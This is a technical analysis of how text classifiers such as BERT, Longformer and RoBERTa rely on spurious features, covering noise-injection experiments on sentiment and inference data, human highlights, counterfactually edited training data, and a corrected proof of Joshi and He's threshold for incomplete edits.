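For the SVM, the pattern nearly vanishes with attention and is weak with saliency. For BERT it reverses. Replacing every word that attention had picked left BERT at 90.3 percent on original reviews and 79.3 on Amazon, so those words can't have been essential. (On Yelp, BERT's accuracy stayed near 85 percent up to 90 percent noise and then dropped to 68.9, which looks more like a failed run than an effect of the last few words.)

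The strong prediction holds up no better with the automatic methods. Replacing all the words that attention had not selected lowered the SVM's accuracy from 73.2% to 67.8% on Amazon and from 79.9% to 74.4% on Yelp. When saliency was used to select the words, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on Twitter but fell on Amazon and Yelp.

This supports the claim that editors find something the automatic methods miss, but how strongly depends on how many words each method picked. If attention picked only a few words per review, replacing them would do little harm even if they were causal, and replacing everything else would destroy most of the text. The attention weights also come from the BiLSTM, so the words they pick may overlap little with the words BERT uses. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen words would show how much of each effect comes from which words were replaced and how much from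 how many.

### Small amounts of noise

At low noise levels, BERT's results seem to fit the strong prediction. With 10 to 30 percent of the unmarked words replaced, it scored about 1.5 points higher on Yelp than without noise and 2.4 to 3.0 points higher on Amazon, but no higher on Twitter. On revised reviews, its score rose from 82.2 without noise to 92.8 at the lowest noise level.

The jump has little to do with unmarked words. Kaushik and colleagues picked words in these reviews in three ways, and for each way they replaced either the picked words or the others, which gave six treatments for BERT.

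| Words replaced, 10% noise | Originals | Revised | Amazon | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.4 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| Marked by editors | 87.4 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Not marked by editors | 88.2 | 92.8 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| Picked by attention | 93.0 | 91.2 | 77.3 | 83.5 |
| Not picked by attention | 86.9 | 92.3 | 79.5 | 85.8 |
| Picked by saliency | 91.1 | 93.4 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
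| Not picked by saliency | 90.5 | 92.1 | 77.5 | 88.0 |

In five of the six treatments, BERT's accuracy on revised reviews rose to between 91 and 94 percent. The largest gains on the revised, Amazon and Yelp reviews came from adding noise to the words rated most influential by saliency scores. If those words were causal, the theory would predict losses.

One explanation for the apparent gains is that the unnoised run was poor. Its scores of 87.4 and 82.2 are identical to those Kaushik and colleagues published in 2019, so they may have reused the old scores without retraining BERT. If an unnoised BERT trained in the same way as the noised runs would score about 92 on revised reviews, then small amounts of noise in unmarked words neither help nor hurt. BERT can score higher than 82.2 on revised reviews without noise. Katakkar and colleagues trained it on 1,200 other film reviews without using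 the highlighted passages, and it averaged 89.3 over five runs on the same kind of revised reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Alternatively, a little random text may improve BERT's training regardless of where it goes, by making the examples harder to memorise. This benefit would have nothing to do with causal or spurious features. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models fine-tuned for classification. Models trained with random words in place of written explanations did better than models trained with neither, though worse than models trained with real explanations. The paper suggests that the random words act as regularisation.

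In either case, adding noise to the words that editors marked is the only one of the six treatments that lowered accuracy on revised reviews at 10 percent noise. BERT's accuracy on revised reviews is 13 to 15 points lower with this treatment than in the other noised runs. That comparison does not involve the doubtful baseline, and it favours the view that editors' marks are special.

The gains of 2.4 points on Amazon and 1.7 on Yelp at 10 percent noise could also be due to chance. When Katakkar and colleagues ran BERT without added noise, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 points on Amazon and 1.7 on Yelp. If the runs by Kaushik and colleagues varied as much, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 3.1 points on Amazon and 1.1 on Yelp. The losses at full noise are too large for chance to explain.

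The SVM's baseline does not have this problem. At 10 percent noise, the SVM's Yelp accuracy was between 79.8 and 80.1 in all four treatments with attention and saliency, compared with 79.9 without noise. Its gains from noise in the unmarked words grew gradually as the noise increased.

### Reviews with highlighted passages

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment on another set of film reviews, published by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko in 2007. It has 1,800 reviews in which annotators highlighted the passages that indicate the verdict, instead of rewriting them as in the edited set, and 200 more for testing. These reviews are much longer, with up to 2,678 words and punctuation marks, compared with 330 in the edited set. They replaced BERT with Longformer, a pretrained network designed for long documents.

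| Classifier | Test data | No noise | Marked, 100% | Unmarked, 50% | Unmarked, 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | Same source | 87.5 | 76.5 | 83.0 | 50.0 |
| SVM | Amazon | 68.6 | 51.8 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| SVM | Yelp | 76.2 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 61.6 |
| BiLSTM | Same source | 80.3 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| BiLSTM | Amazon | 50.0 | 49.4 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| BiLSTM | Yelp | 50.5 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 70.0 |
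| Longformer | Same source | 97.5 | 83.5 | 93.4 | 80.2 |
| Longformer | Amazon | 81.8 | 57.9 | 84.2 | 76.9 |
| Longformer | Yelp | 88.6 | 62.2 | 89.9 | 84.7 |

The weak prediction holds throughout the table. The strong prediction holds for all three classifiers when half of the unmarked words are random, but only for the BiLSTM when all of them are. When half are random, the gains in accuracy range from 0.4 to 4.7 points. The largest gains are for the BiLSTM on Yelp and for Longformer on Twitter, where Longformer's accuracy rose from 80.3 to 84.6.

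Kaushik and colleagues describe some of these results more favourably in their text than their appendix supports. They report that full noise in the unmarked words raised Longformer's accuracy on Yelp by 3.9 points, but in the appendix it falls by 3.9 points, from 88.6 to 84.7, so they seem to have left out a minus sign. They also report that the SVM lost 17.3 points on reviews from the same source, but in the appendix it falls from 87.5 to 50.0, a loss of 37.5 points. Longformer's loss in the same column is 17.3 points, and someone probably copied that number into the sentence about the SVM. With the sign corrected, neither pretrained network meets the strong prediction at full noise.

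The BiLSTM gives the most striking support for the theory. Without noise, it classified 80.3 percent of film reviews correctly but did no better than guessing on any outside source. With every unmarked word replaced, it did worse on film reviews but scored 70.0 percent on Yelp. Under the linear models, this would mean that the BiLSTM had put a very large weight on spurious features, which the noise then removed. But a network that learns nothing transferable from 1,800 reviews is a poor classifier, and the noise may have helped it find the few useful passages in very long reviews.

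Oddly, the SVM trained on highlighted words and random filler got 50.0 percent of film reviews right, no better than guessing, but 61.6 percent of Yelp reviews. It may have given every film review the same label, which would score exactly 50.0 percent if the test set is balanced. Long film reviews contain hundreds of words that appeared in its training data only as random filler, and together these could have outweighed the few words that express a judgement. This would affect shorter Yelp reviews less.

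With full noise in the unmarked words, Longformer lost far less than BERT did on the edited reviews (4.9 points against 14.4 on Amazon). Part of the reason may be that annotators highlighted whole phrases, such as "worst film since Johnny English", which remain readable when everything around them is random. Editors, by contrast, often changed a single adjective, and the noise removed its context.

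Kaushik and colleagues also used attention and saliency to pick words in these reviews, but the published numbers are not reliable. With noise in the picked words, the SVM's scores are identical for attention and saliency on all five test sets and at every noise level, although the two methods are unlikely to pick the same words. In the attention experiment, Longformer's accuracies on Amazon with noise in the other words match its accuracies on film reviews from 20 percent noise onwards, except at 80 percent, where one is 79.3 and the other is 69.3.

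### Unequal numbers of words

The same percentage of noise replaces more unmarked words than marked ones, because film reviews have many more unmarked words. Suppose a review has 150 words and an editor changed 30 of them. Full noise would then replace 30 words if applied to the marked words and 120 if applied to the unmarked ones. To replace equal numbers of words, one would compare full noise in the marked words with 25 percent noise in the unmarked ones.

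On that basis, the weak prediction holds by a much wider margin. BERT scored 52.3 on Yelp with all marked words replaced and about 85 with 20 to 30 percent of the unmarked words replaced. The SVM scored 51.5 in the first case and between 80 and 82 in the second. Kaushik and colleagues allow for this by drawing a line on their graphs at the percentage where the typical numbers of replaced words are equal.

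The wider margin adds little support for the noise explanation, though, since any classifier should rely more on a word that expresses an opinion than on an average word. Even on original film reviews, where spurious associations can still hold, the same comparison gives the SVM 76.7 against 86 to 89.

The imbalance affects the test of the strong prediction differently. Full noise in the unmarked words leaves only a fifth of the review intact in this example, so accuracy may fall because the text is destroyed, not because useful features are lost. The results at half noise or less are a fairer test for networks that read words in context. In that range, Longformer gained on all three outside sources at 50 percent noise, but BERT's gains on Amazon and Yelp depend on a doubtful baseline.

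Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on language models from 2025 or 2026. A replication would need several unnoised runs with the same training settings as the noised ones, and a control with the same number of randomly chosen words. It could also delete the unmarked words from both the training and test reviews, to keep random text from disrupting a pretrained network.

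## Adding noise to sentence pairs in language inference

Kaushik and colleagues also ran the noise test on language inference, where the label shows whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. In one pair, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The same premise would entail that an adult is touching a stick, since that must be true whenever the premise is, and it would be neutral toward the claim that the adult is a police officer.

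As with film reviews, noise in the marked words hurt performance more than noise in the unmarked ones. But performance did not improve on any test set when every unmarked word was random.

### The pairs

The example comes from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises describe photographs. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had workers read each pair with its label, highlight the words they considered essential to the label, and explain the label in a sentence. This experiment uses the highlighted words as the marked words, so it involves no edits.

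Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) report in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that an average pair has 21.3 words, of which workers marked 5.0. With so few marked words, noise can't increase in steps of 10 percent, so Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words. No neutral pair had that many, probably because workers could highlight only the hypothesis in neutral pairs, and hypotheses are short. The researchers balanced the two remaining labels, entailment and contradiction, and trained BERT on the result. Katakkar and colleagues later reused this selection of 6,318 pairs, about 1 percent of the collection.

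Two of the four outside test sets came from the counterfactually augmented data that Kaushik and colleagues collected in 2019, one with revised premises and one with revised hypotheses. The other two came from MNLI, which has sentence pairs from many kinds of writing and speech. Its "matched" set uses the same genres as MNLI's training data, and its "mismatched" set uses different ones.

### Accuracy under noise

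In many of the selected pairs, the marked words far outnumber the unmarked ones, so the same percentage of noise replaces more marked words than unmarked ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that this is why noise in marked words did so much more harm. They also ran a version restricted to pairs in which the numbers of marked and unmarked words are within 30 percent of each other, but the main text of their paper discusses only the version without this restriction.

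| Test data | No noise | Marked, 100% | Unmarked, 100% | Similar numbers: no noise | Similar numbers: marked, 100% | Similar numbers: unmarked, 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same source | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Revised premises | 72.7 | 51.4 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Revised hypotheses | 84.7 | 53.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 70.8 |
| MNLI, matched | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
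| MNLI, mismatched | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 76.1 | 54.4 | 61.1 |

In the first version, full noise in the marked words lowered scores by 19.7 points in domain and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on the out-of-domain sets. Full noise in the unmarked words lowered scores by 6.2 points in domain and by 2.3 to 5.5 points out of domain. When the numbers of marked and unmarked words were similar, noise in the marked words lowered scores by 20.3 points in domain and by 15.4 to 21.7 points out of domain, while noise in the unmarked words lowered them by 15.1 points in domain and by 4.4 to 15.0 points out of domain.

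In both versions, noise in unmarked words therefore does less harm than noise in marked words on all four out-of-domain sets, consistent with the weak prediction. But the difference is much smaller in the second version, at 6.7 to 11.0 points instead of 17.5 to 26.0, so much of the original difference evidently came from the number of words replaced.

The strong prediction, that noise in unmarked words raises accuracy out of domain, fails at full noise. The only gains at any noise level were on revised premises, where accuracy rose by 0.8 points at 10 percent noise in the first version and by 1.4 in the second. Chance could easily explain both gains, because when Katakkar and colleagues trained BERT on the same selection, its scores on revised premises had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs.

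Revised premises are still the most favourable case for the theory. The BiLSTM trained only on hypotheses showed that the wording patterns that give away the label in SNLI fail on this set. If those patterns are in the unmarked words, adding noise to those words should do the least harm here, as it did in both versions.

Noise in unmarked words lowered BERT's accuracy by fewer points on every outside set than in domain, but BERT also had less to lose on the outside sets, where its accuracy was closer to chance. If chance is 50 percent on every set, BERT lost 15 percent of its advantage over chance in domain in the first version, compared with 10 percent on revised premises, 16 percent on revised hypotheses and 18 to 19 percent on MNLI. In the second version, it lost 38 percent in domain, 26 and 29 percent on the revised sets, and 51 and 57 percent on MNLI. By this measure, the unmarked words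 were more useful on MNLI than on SNLI, which is the opposite of what one would expect of spurious features.

The MNLI losses in the second version may be overstated, however. The first 10 percent of noise lowered accuracy on MNLI by 6.5 to 9.6 points, whichever words it replaced, compared with only 0.7 to 1.7 points in the first version. The unnoised run may have differed from the noised ones in some other way, or it may have scored higher by chance. Raising the noise from 10 percent to full lowered accuracy on the two MNLI sets by 5.7 and 6.9 points when the noise was in the unmarked words, and by 11.8 and 12.1 points when it was in the marked words.

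When random words replaced all the marked ones, BERT still got about 70 percent of SNLI pairs right but was close to chance on most of the outside sets. The SVM showed a similar pattern on film reviews. SNLI's unmarked words therefore probably include some spurious features. Replacing all the unmarked words removes these features along with everything else those words convey, and accuracy fell overall.

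### Causes among the unmarked words

In a film review, "awful" is evidence of a negative verdict whatever words surround it. In language inference, the label depends on how two texts relate, and few words favour one label by themselves. "Empty-handed" contradicts "holds a stick" only because both sentences are about an adult, presumably the same one. If noise changed the premise to "A statue dressed in black holds a stick", the contradiction would disappear, although the worker may not have marked "adult".

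The annotation instructions make such omissions likely. Camburu and colleagues encouraged workers to focus on the less obvious elements rather than on parts of the premise repeated word for word in the hypothesis. Repeated words often show that the two sentences are about the same person or thing, so workers may leave part of the cause unmarked.

A small model shows why this matters for the test. Let p be +1 if the premise mentions an adult and −1 if it mentions a child, and let h be the same for the hypothesis. Suppose the label is +1 (entailment) when the two agree and −1 (contradiction) when they differ, so that

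y = p·h.

If all four combinations are equally common, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, neither word alone predicts the label, but a classifier that combines them classifies every pair correctly. If the worker marked only the word in the hypothesis, replacing the unmarked word in the premise with a random one would reduce accuracy to 50 percent, just as replacing the marked word would. The linear models used in the noise explanation cannot represent such a feature, because in them x₂ is related to the label only through a confounder.

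Carton and colleagues give a real example of marked words that a classifier needs but cannot use alone. In the premise a man sits on a couch, in the hypothesis he is lying down, and the worker marked only the two verbs. Removing the verbs lowered the probability of the classifier's original prediction by 0.999, and removing everything else lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues think the classifier had not learned that sitting rules out lying down. It may also have needed the other words to tell that both verbs were about the same man, or it may have responded badly to an input of two verbs. Across whole datasets, Carton and colleagues found that marked words depend on one another more in tasks that relate two texts than in tasks that classify one.

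*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for highlights chosen by a program. On the same pairs, T5, a pretrained network, kept its predictions much better when given phrases that interact with one another than when given single highlighted words (scores of 1.003 and 4.848, where lower is better). But randomly chosen interacting phrases scored 2.615, so some of the improvement may come from keeping more text.

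The words that workers mark can also be spurious. "Sleeping" and "nobody" occur mostly in contradictory hypotheses in SNLI, so a classifier can use them to predict contradiction without the premise. But if a dog is swimming in the premise and sleeping in the hypothesis, "sleeping" also helps make the pair contradictory, and a worker would naturally mark it. Adding noise to that word removes both a causal feature and a spurious one, so the experiment can't separate the two as cleanly as the linear models do.

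### Training on highlighted words

Katakkar and colleagues compared the two tasks by testing whether classifiers do better out of domain when their training data also marks the words people highlighted. They added no noise or revised examples. They used 1,200 film reviews and the 6,318 inference pairs, trained BERT and a similar pretrained network called ELECTRA, and averaged the results over five runs.

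One method, which I'll call tagging, trains a network to predict the label and the highlighted words at the same time. The other is the extraction method that had raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon and Yelp reviews. Its final classifier receives only the words that an extractor selects.

For sentiment, tagging raised accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons on outside test sets. Extraction raised it in only five, but its gains on Amazon and Yelp were larger than those from tagging. With extraction, ELECTRA's accuracy rose from 72.8 to 84.2 on Amazon and from 79.0 to 94.7 on Yelp. With tagging, it rose to 75.5 on Amazon and 84.6 on Yelp. An SVM trained to depend on the highlighted passages improved from 50.9 to 68.7 on Amazon and from 55.7 to 74.8 on Yelp.

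The inference results are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and are usually close to accuracy when the classes are balanced.

| Test data | BERT, labels only | BERT, tagging | BERT, extraction | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, tagging | ELECTRA, extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same source | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Revised premises | 62.9 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 80.8 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
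| Revised hypotheses | 76.9 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 79.7 |
| MNLI, matched | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 71.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 75.7 |

Tagging raised BERT's scores on the revised sets by 3.7 and 3.6 points, about one standard deviation across runs, and slightly lowered its scores on MNLI. It lowered ELECTRA's scores on all five sets, by about 4.5 points on MNLI. Nearly all of that loss on the matched set appeared when only a quarter of the training pairs had highlights.

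Extraction is more informative here because it removes the unselected words in both training and testing instead of filling the text with random words. With extraction, ELECTRA lost 8.6 to 10.9 points on the outside sets, whereas it had gained 15.7 on Yelp reviews. This suggests that meaningless text was not the only cause of the losses under noise, and that the unmarked words contain information a classifier needs. However, the scores would also fall if the extractor often missed marked words.

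Katakkar and colleagues offer a related explanation. Annotators highlighted 21 percent of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews and 80 percent in the inference pairs. When so much of the vocabulary is highlighted, the same word may support entailment in one pair and contradiction in another. But the 80 percent is partly a result of selecting pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and it doesn't measure how consistently a word goes with one label. Their check of consistency for sentiment also gives this explanation little support. Of the highlighted words that also occur in Amazon reviews, only 47.6 percent were associated with the same label there, although BERT gained most on Amazon. Many of the highlighted words may be neutral ones inside longer highlighted phrases.

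Highlights may also strengthen a shortcut based on word overlap. Katakkar and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words the two sentences share divided by the number that occur in either. It averaged 0.25 for entailment and 0.16 for contradiction. Among highlighted words alone, the averages were 0.30 and 0.09, so a classifier that concentrates on those words could learn to treat overlap as a sign of entailment. One error they list fits this explanation, with a premise in which a man pushes a cart of display boards and a hypothesis in which he pulls them. Another does not fit, because the classifier missed an entailment between two sentences that share most of their words.

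However, highlights can help in inference. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT on all of SNLI, adding a penalty that pushed its attention towards the words in workers' explanations. Over 25 runs, average accuracy rose by 0.40 points on SNLI, by 0.91 and 0.84 on the matched and mismatched MNLI sets, and by 1.59 on HANS, a set of pairs on which shortcuts based on sentence structure fail. When they shuffled the target words within each sentence, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, so the gains depended on which words people had chosen.

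Katakkar and colleagues suggest that guiding attention explains the different result. Stacey and colleagues also used far more data, all three labels, and pairs with any number of marked words. Leaving the whole text available can't be the only reason they succeeded, because tagging also leaves it available.

The contrast between the tasks mainly limits where the noise explanation's linear models apply. These models predict that relying on marked words helps if the unmarked words are spurious, which seems roughly true of film reviews and false of inference pairs. The lack of gains in inference therefore doesn't refute the models. Still, the gains in sentiment don't establish that classifiers use spurious words because of noise, since Katakkar and colleagues never varied or measured the noise in the causal features. Highlights could make a classifier rely less on "horror" whether it had used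 the word because of noise, a penalty on large weights or the order in which it learned its features.

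## Edits that change only some of the causal features

Edited examples, like highlighted words, have helped less in language inference than in sentiment analysis. If editing breaks the link between spurious features and the label, a classifier trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) should do better on new sources than one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Two studies from 2020 made this comparison outside sentiment analysis, and neither found a clear advantage for CAD. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* suggests that this is because editors often change only one of several features that could decide the label, which makes the other causal features look spurious.

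### Edited copies compared with ordinary examples

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three sets of sentence pairs. The first was the 2019 CAD, which has about 1,700 SNLI pairs and four edited copies of each, for a total of 8,300 pairs. The second had 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, which they sampled five times to average out random variation between samples. The third had only the 1,700 original pairs. They repeated each training run 20 times with different settings and compared the median accuracies on MNLI.

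The networks trained on CAD were more accurate on MNLI than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no more accurate than those trained on ordinary pairs. The edited copies therefore helped, but no more than the same number of new pairs would have.

This could be because an edited copy repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 different four-word sequences in the ordinary pairs, 42,500 in CAD and 21,500 in the originals alone. If varied text is what helps on MNLI, CAD's edits have to make up for its less varied text.

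MNLI may also be a poor test of whether editing helps. Its hypotheses were collected in much the same way as SNLI's, so some of the wording habits that predict the label in SNLI probably occur there too. In the two-class model with all means and variances set to 1, suppose the spurious feature's mean in the new source is θ times its mean in training. The fit to unedited data then has accuracy Φ[(1+θ)/√2], and the fit to completely edited data has accuracy Φ(1), or 84.1 percent. Editing therefore helps only if θ is below about 0.41.

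BERT's scores in the 2019 paper by Kaushik and colleagues are consistent with this. CAD raised its accuracy from 44.6 to 64.6 percent on pairs with revised premises, where wording habits in the hypothesis mislead a classifier, and lowered it from 77.8 to 73.5 percent on original SNLI pairs, where those habits predict the label. The edits evidently reduced BERT's reliance on the hypothesis alone, but they did not improve RoBERTa on MNLI.

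In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied whether edits are worth their price. They used BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers added or removed up to four terms in a question to flip its answer, and kept editing until a trained RoBERTa model assigned low confidence to the correct answer. Other workers then checked the new questions. This process expanded about 4,000 questions to 17,000.

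Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs r, so a group of one new question and three edits costs 1 + 3r. If r = 0.6, a budget of 1,500 units buys either 1,500 new questions or about 2,140 questions in groups of four. At that ratio, Khashabi and colleagues found that RoBERTa did 9 percent better on questions edited by experts when it trained on the groups than when it trained on only new questions, and 4.5 percent better on yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. At r = 1, both training sets have 1,500 questions, and RoBERTa did about equally well with either.

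The MultiRC test has only 260 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points would be about 12 questions. The gain also came with 43 percent more training data. It is uncertain whether edited questions are cheaper than new ones. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost about $0.60, but Joshi and He cite a study by Bowman and colleagues that found similar costs for editing and writing from scratch.

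### How a causal feature comes to look spurious

Joshi and He illustrate their explanation with a premise in which a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "The two children near the lady are eating something." One worker might turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", and another by changing "two" to "three". If all workers change the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels, just as "horror" does in the edited film reviews. A classifier trained on these pairs learns to ignore the number, although the number decides the label in other pairs.

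Their two-class model shows this with three features. Let x₁ be the causal feature that editors change, x₃ a causal feature that they leave alone, and x₂ the spurious feature. Given the label y, the features are independent, each with variance 1, and their means are

x₁: y√m,  x₃: y√(1−m),  x₂: y.

The squared means of the two causal features add up to 1, and m is the edited feature's share of that sum. (Joshi and He allow many features of each kind, but only these sums affect the result.)

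Complete edits shift every causal feature to its mean under the opposite label. An incomplete edit shifts only x₁, by −2y√m. With the new label y′ = −y, the edited copy has

x₁ = y′√m + e₁,  x₃ = −y′√(1−m) + e₃,  x₂ = −y′ + e₂,

where the e terms are the original's random deviations from the means. Both x₃ and x₂ now have the opposite relation to the label from the one they had in the original. In the combined set, their covariances with the label and with x₁ are therefore zero, and least squares gives the weights

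√m/(1+m) on x₁, 0 on x₃ and 0 on x₂.

The fit has lost both the spurious feature and the causal feature x₃ because neither has any covariance with the label. More training data cannot restore x₃, since its covariance is zero in a sample of any size.

### When incomplete edits do worse than none

Whether incomplete edits improve the fit depends on how much of the causal information the editors change. Joshi and He define a fit's error as the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of a robust model that uses both causal features and ignores x₂. They measure this error on a source where x₂ has mean 0, variance 1 and no relation to the label. According to their Proposition 1, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if m is below (1+√13)/6, or about 0.767.

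The published proof contains a mistake, and the correct threshold is 1/2. The correction and the calculations with this model below are original to this report.

The robust model has weights √m/2 on x₁ and √(1−m)/2 on x₃. The fit to unedited data has weights √m/3 on x₁, √(1−m)/3 on x₃ and 1/3 on x₂. Each of its causal weights is too small by one sixth of that feature's mean, which contributes 2/36 to the error, and its spurious weight on x₂ contributes 1/9. The total is 1/6, as the paper states.

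For incomplete edits, write P for the robust model's prediction and Q for the prediction of the fit, √m·x₁/(1+m). The error is the average of

(P − Q)² = P² + Q² − 2PQ.

The average of P² is 1/2. The variance of x₁ is 1 + m, so the average of Q² is m/(1+m). The remaining term is

2·E[PQ] = [√m/(1+m)]·[√m·Var(x₁) + √(1−m)·Cov(x₁,x₃)].

The mistake is in this term. The proof treats the covariance between x₁ and x₃ as zero, which makes the term equal to m. But x₁ and x₃ both depend on the label, so they are independent only among examples with the same label. Across all examples their covariance is √m·√(1−m), and the term is

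[m(1+m) + m(1−m)]/(1+m) = 2m/(1+m).

The proof does include this covariance when it calculates the average of P², so its two steps are inconsistent. The published and corrected errors are

published: 1/2 + m/(1+m) − m

corrected: 1/2 + m/(1+m) − 2m/(1+m) = (1−m)/[2(1+m)].

The corrected error exceeds 1/6 when 3(1−m) > 1+m, or m < 1/2.

The same result can be found by comparing mean squared errors. On the test source, the robust model is also the best linear predictor of y, so a fit's error as defined here equals its mean squared error in predicting y minus the robust model's. These are 1/(1+m) for the fit with incomplete edits and 1/2 for the robust model, and the difference is (1−m)/[2(1+m)].

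| Share of causal signal edited, m | Error, published formula | Error, corrected | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 67.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.386 | 0.214 | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 78.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.056 | 81.4% |
| 1 (complete edits) | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| No edited copies | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |

At m = 0.6, the published formula gives an error of 0.275 with the edits, compared with 0.167 without them, but the edits actually lower the error to 0.125. Accuracy has the same threshold, since it is Φ(√m) with incomplete edits and Φ(1/√2) without any. Proposition 1 is still qualitatively correct that edits do worse than no edits when they change too little of the causal information.

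The threshold for m also depends on the strength of the spurious feature. If the feature's training mean is s instead of 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(1+s²), and incomplete edits raise accuracy only when m is above it. At s = 0.5 the threshold is 0.8. When the spurious feature is weak, removing it helps little, so almost any loss of causal information outweighs the benefit. The unmarked words in film reviews predict the label weakly, so the threshold for reviews would be well above 1/2 if a single value of m could describe them.

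### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He sorted the edits by form because real text has no clear list of causal features. They used rules to identify edits that change a negation, change a number word, replace single words without changing their part of speech, insert words, delete words, or replace a phrase. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited copies, all with the same kind of edit, and tested it on pairs with each of the six kinds. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 unedited pairs.

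The first version of this experiment used one sample of the data with five random seeds, and a later version used five different samples. The table includes both.

| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Number | Negation | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample: ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| One sample: words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
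| One sample: insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| One sample: phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |
| Five samples: ordinary pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Five samples: words replaced | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Five samples: insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Five samples: phrases replaced | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

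The results for insertions match what the model predicts. RoBERTa trained on insertions scored 79.3 on insertions and 67.8 on replaced words, while RoBERTa trained on ordinary pairs scored 74.9 and 75.2. Deletion was the only other kind of edit on which training on insertions gave the higher score. This also fits the model, because a deletion is an insertion with the original and the copy swapped, so both involve the same causal features.

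The evidence for the other kinds of edit is weaker than the first version suggests. Training on replaced words lowered accuracy on all five other kinds with one sample, but raised it on all of them with five samples, and so did training on replaced phrases. The ordinary pairs in the first version apparently gave high accuracy by chance, since their average over five draws is lower on every test set. Insertions are the only kind of edit that clearly did harm in both versions. The largest drop, on negation, comes from a test set of only 80 examples, but drops of 9.0 to 14.3 points are probably too large to be chance.

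The harm also disappeared in an experiment where edits made up a small part of the data. Joshi and He used 7,000 pairs, of which 700 were edited copies of one kind. RoBERTa trained with insertions scored 80.4 on replaced words, compared with 79.9 when trained on ordinary pairs, and was at least as accurate on every other kind of edit. The linear model predicts a milder effect here. With 6,300 originals and 700 copies, an unedited causal feature keeps (6,300 − 700)/7,000, or 80 percent, of its covariance with the label. The spurious feature also keeps 80 percent, so a small share of edits reduces the benefit as well as the harm.

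The results for BoolQ are similar. Because RoBERTa could not learn the task from edited questions alone, Joshi and He put 683 edits of one kind into a training set of 9,427 questions. Edits that replaced words raised accuracy on all five kinds of edit they tested, for example from 65.8 to 77.4 on replaced words and from 57.1 to 66.8 on insertions. Edits to negation raised accuracy on negation from 62.6 to 72.9 but lowered it by about 2.5 points on replaced words and phrases.

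### Variety of edits and amount of data

The two-class model suggests that each edit can be incomplete as long as the edits together cover the causal features. When the two causal features, x₁ and x₃, are equally informative (m = 0.5) and all editors change x₁, accuracy on a source where the spurious feature x₂ is unrelated to the label is 76.0 percent, the same as without edits. If half of the editors change x₁ and the other half change x₃, each causal feature keeps half of its covariance with the label. Least squares then gives each causal feature a weight of 0.257 and the spurious feature a weight of −0.091, and accuracy is 83.4 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for complete edits.

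Joshi and He tested whether more varied edits help by adding one kind of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 SNLI pairs, half of them edited. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of kinds grew. However, they started with insertions, which had transferred worst to other edits, and adding a better kind should help even if variety itself has no value. Starting with replaced phrases, or trying several orders, would have been a stricter test.

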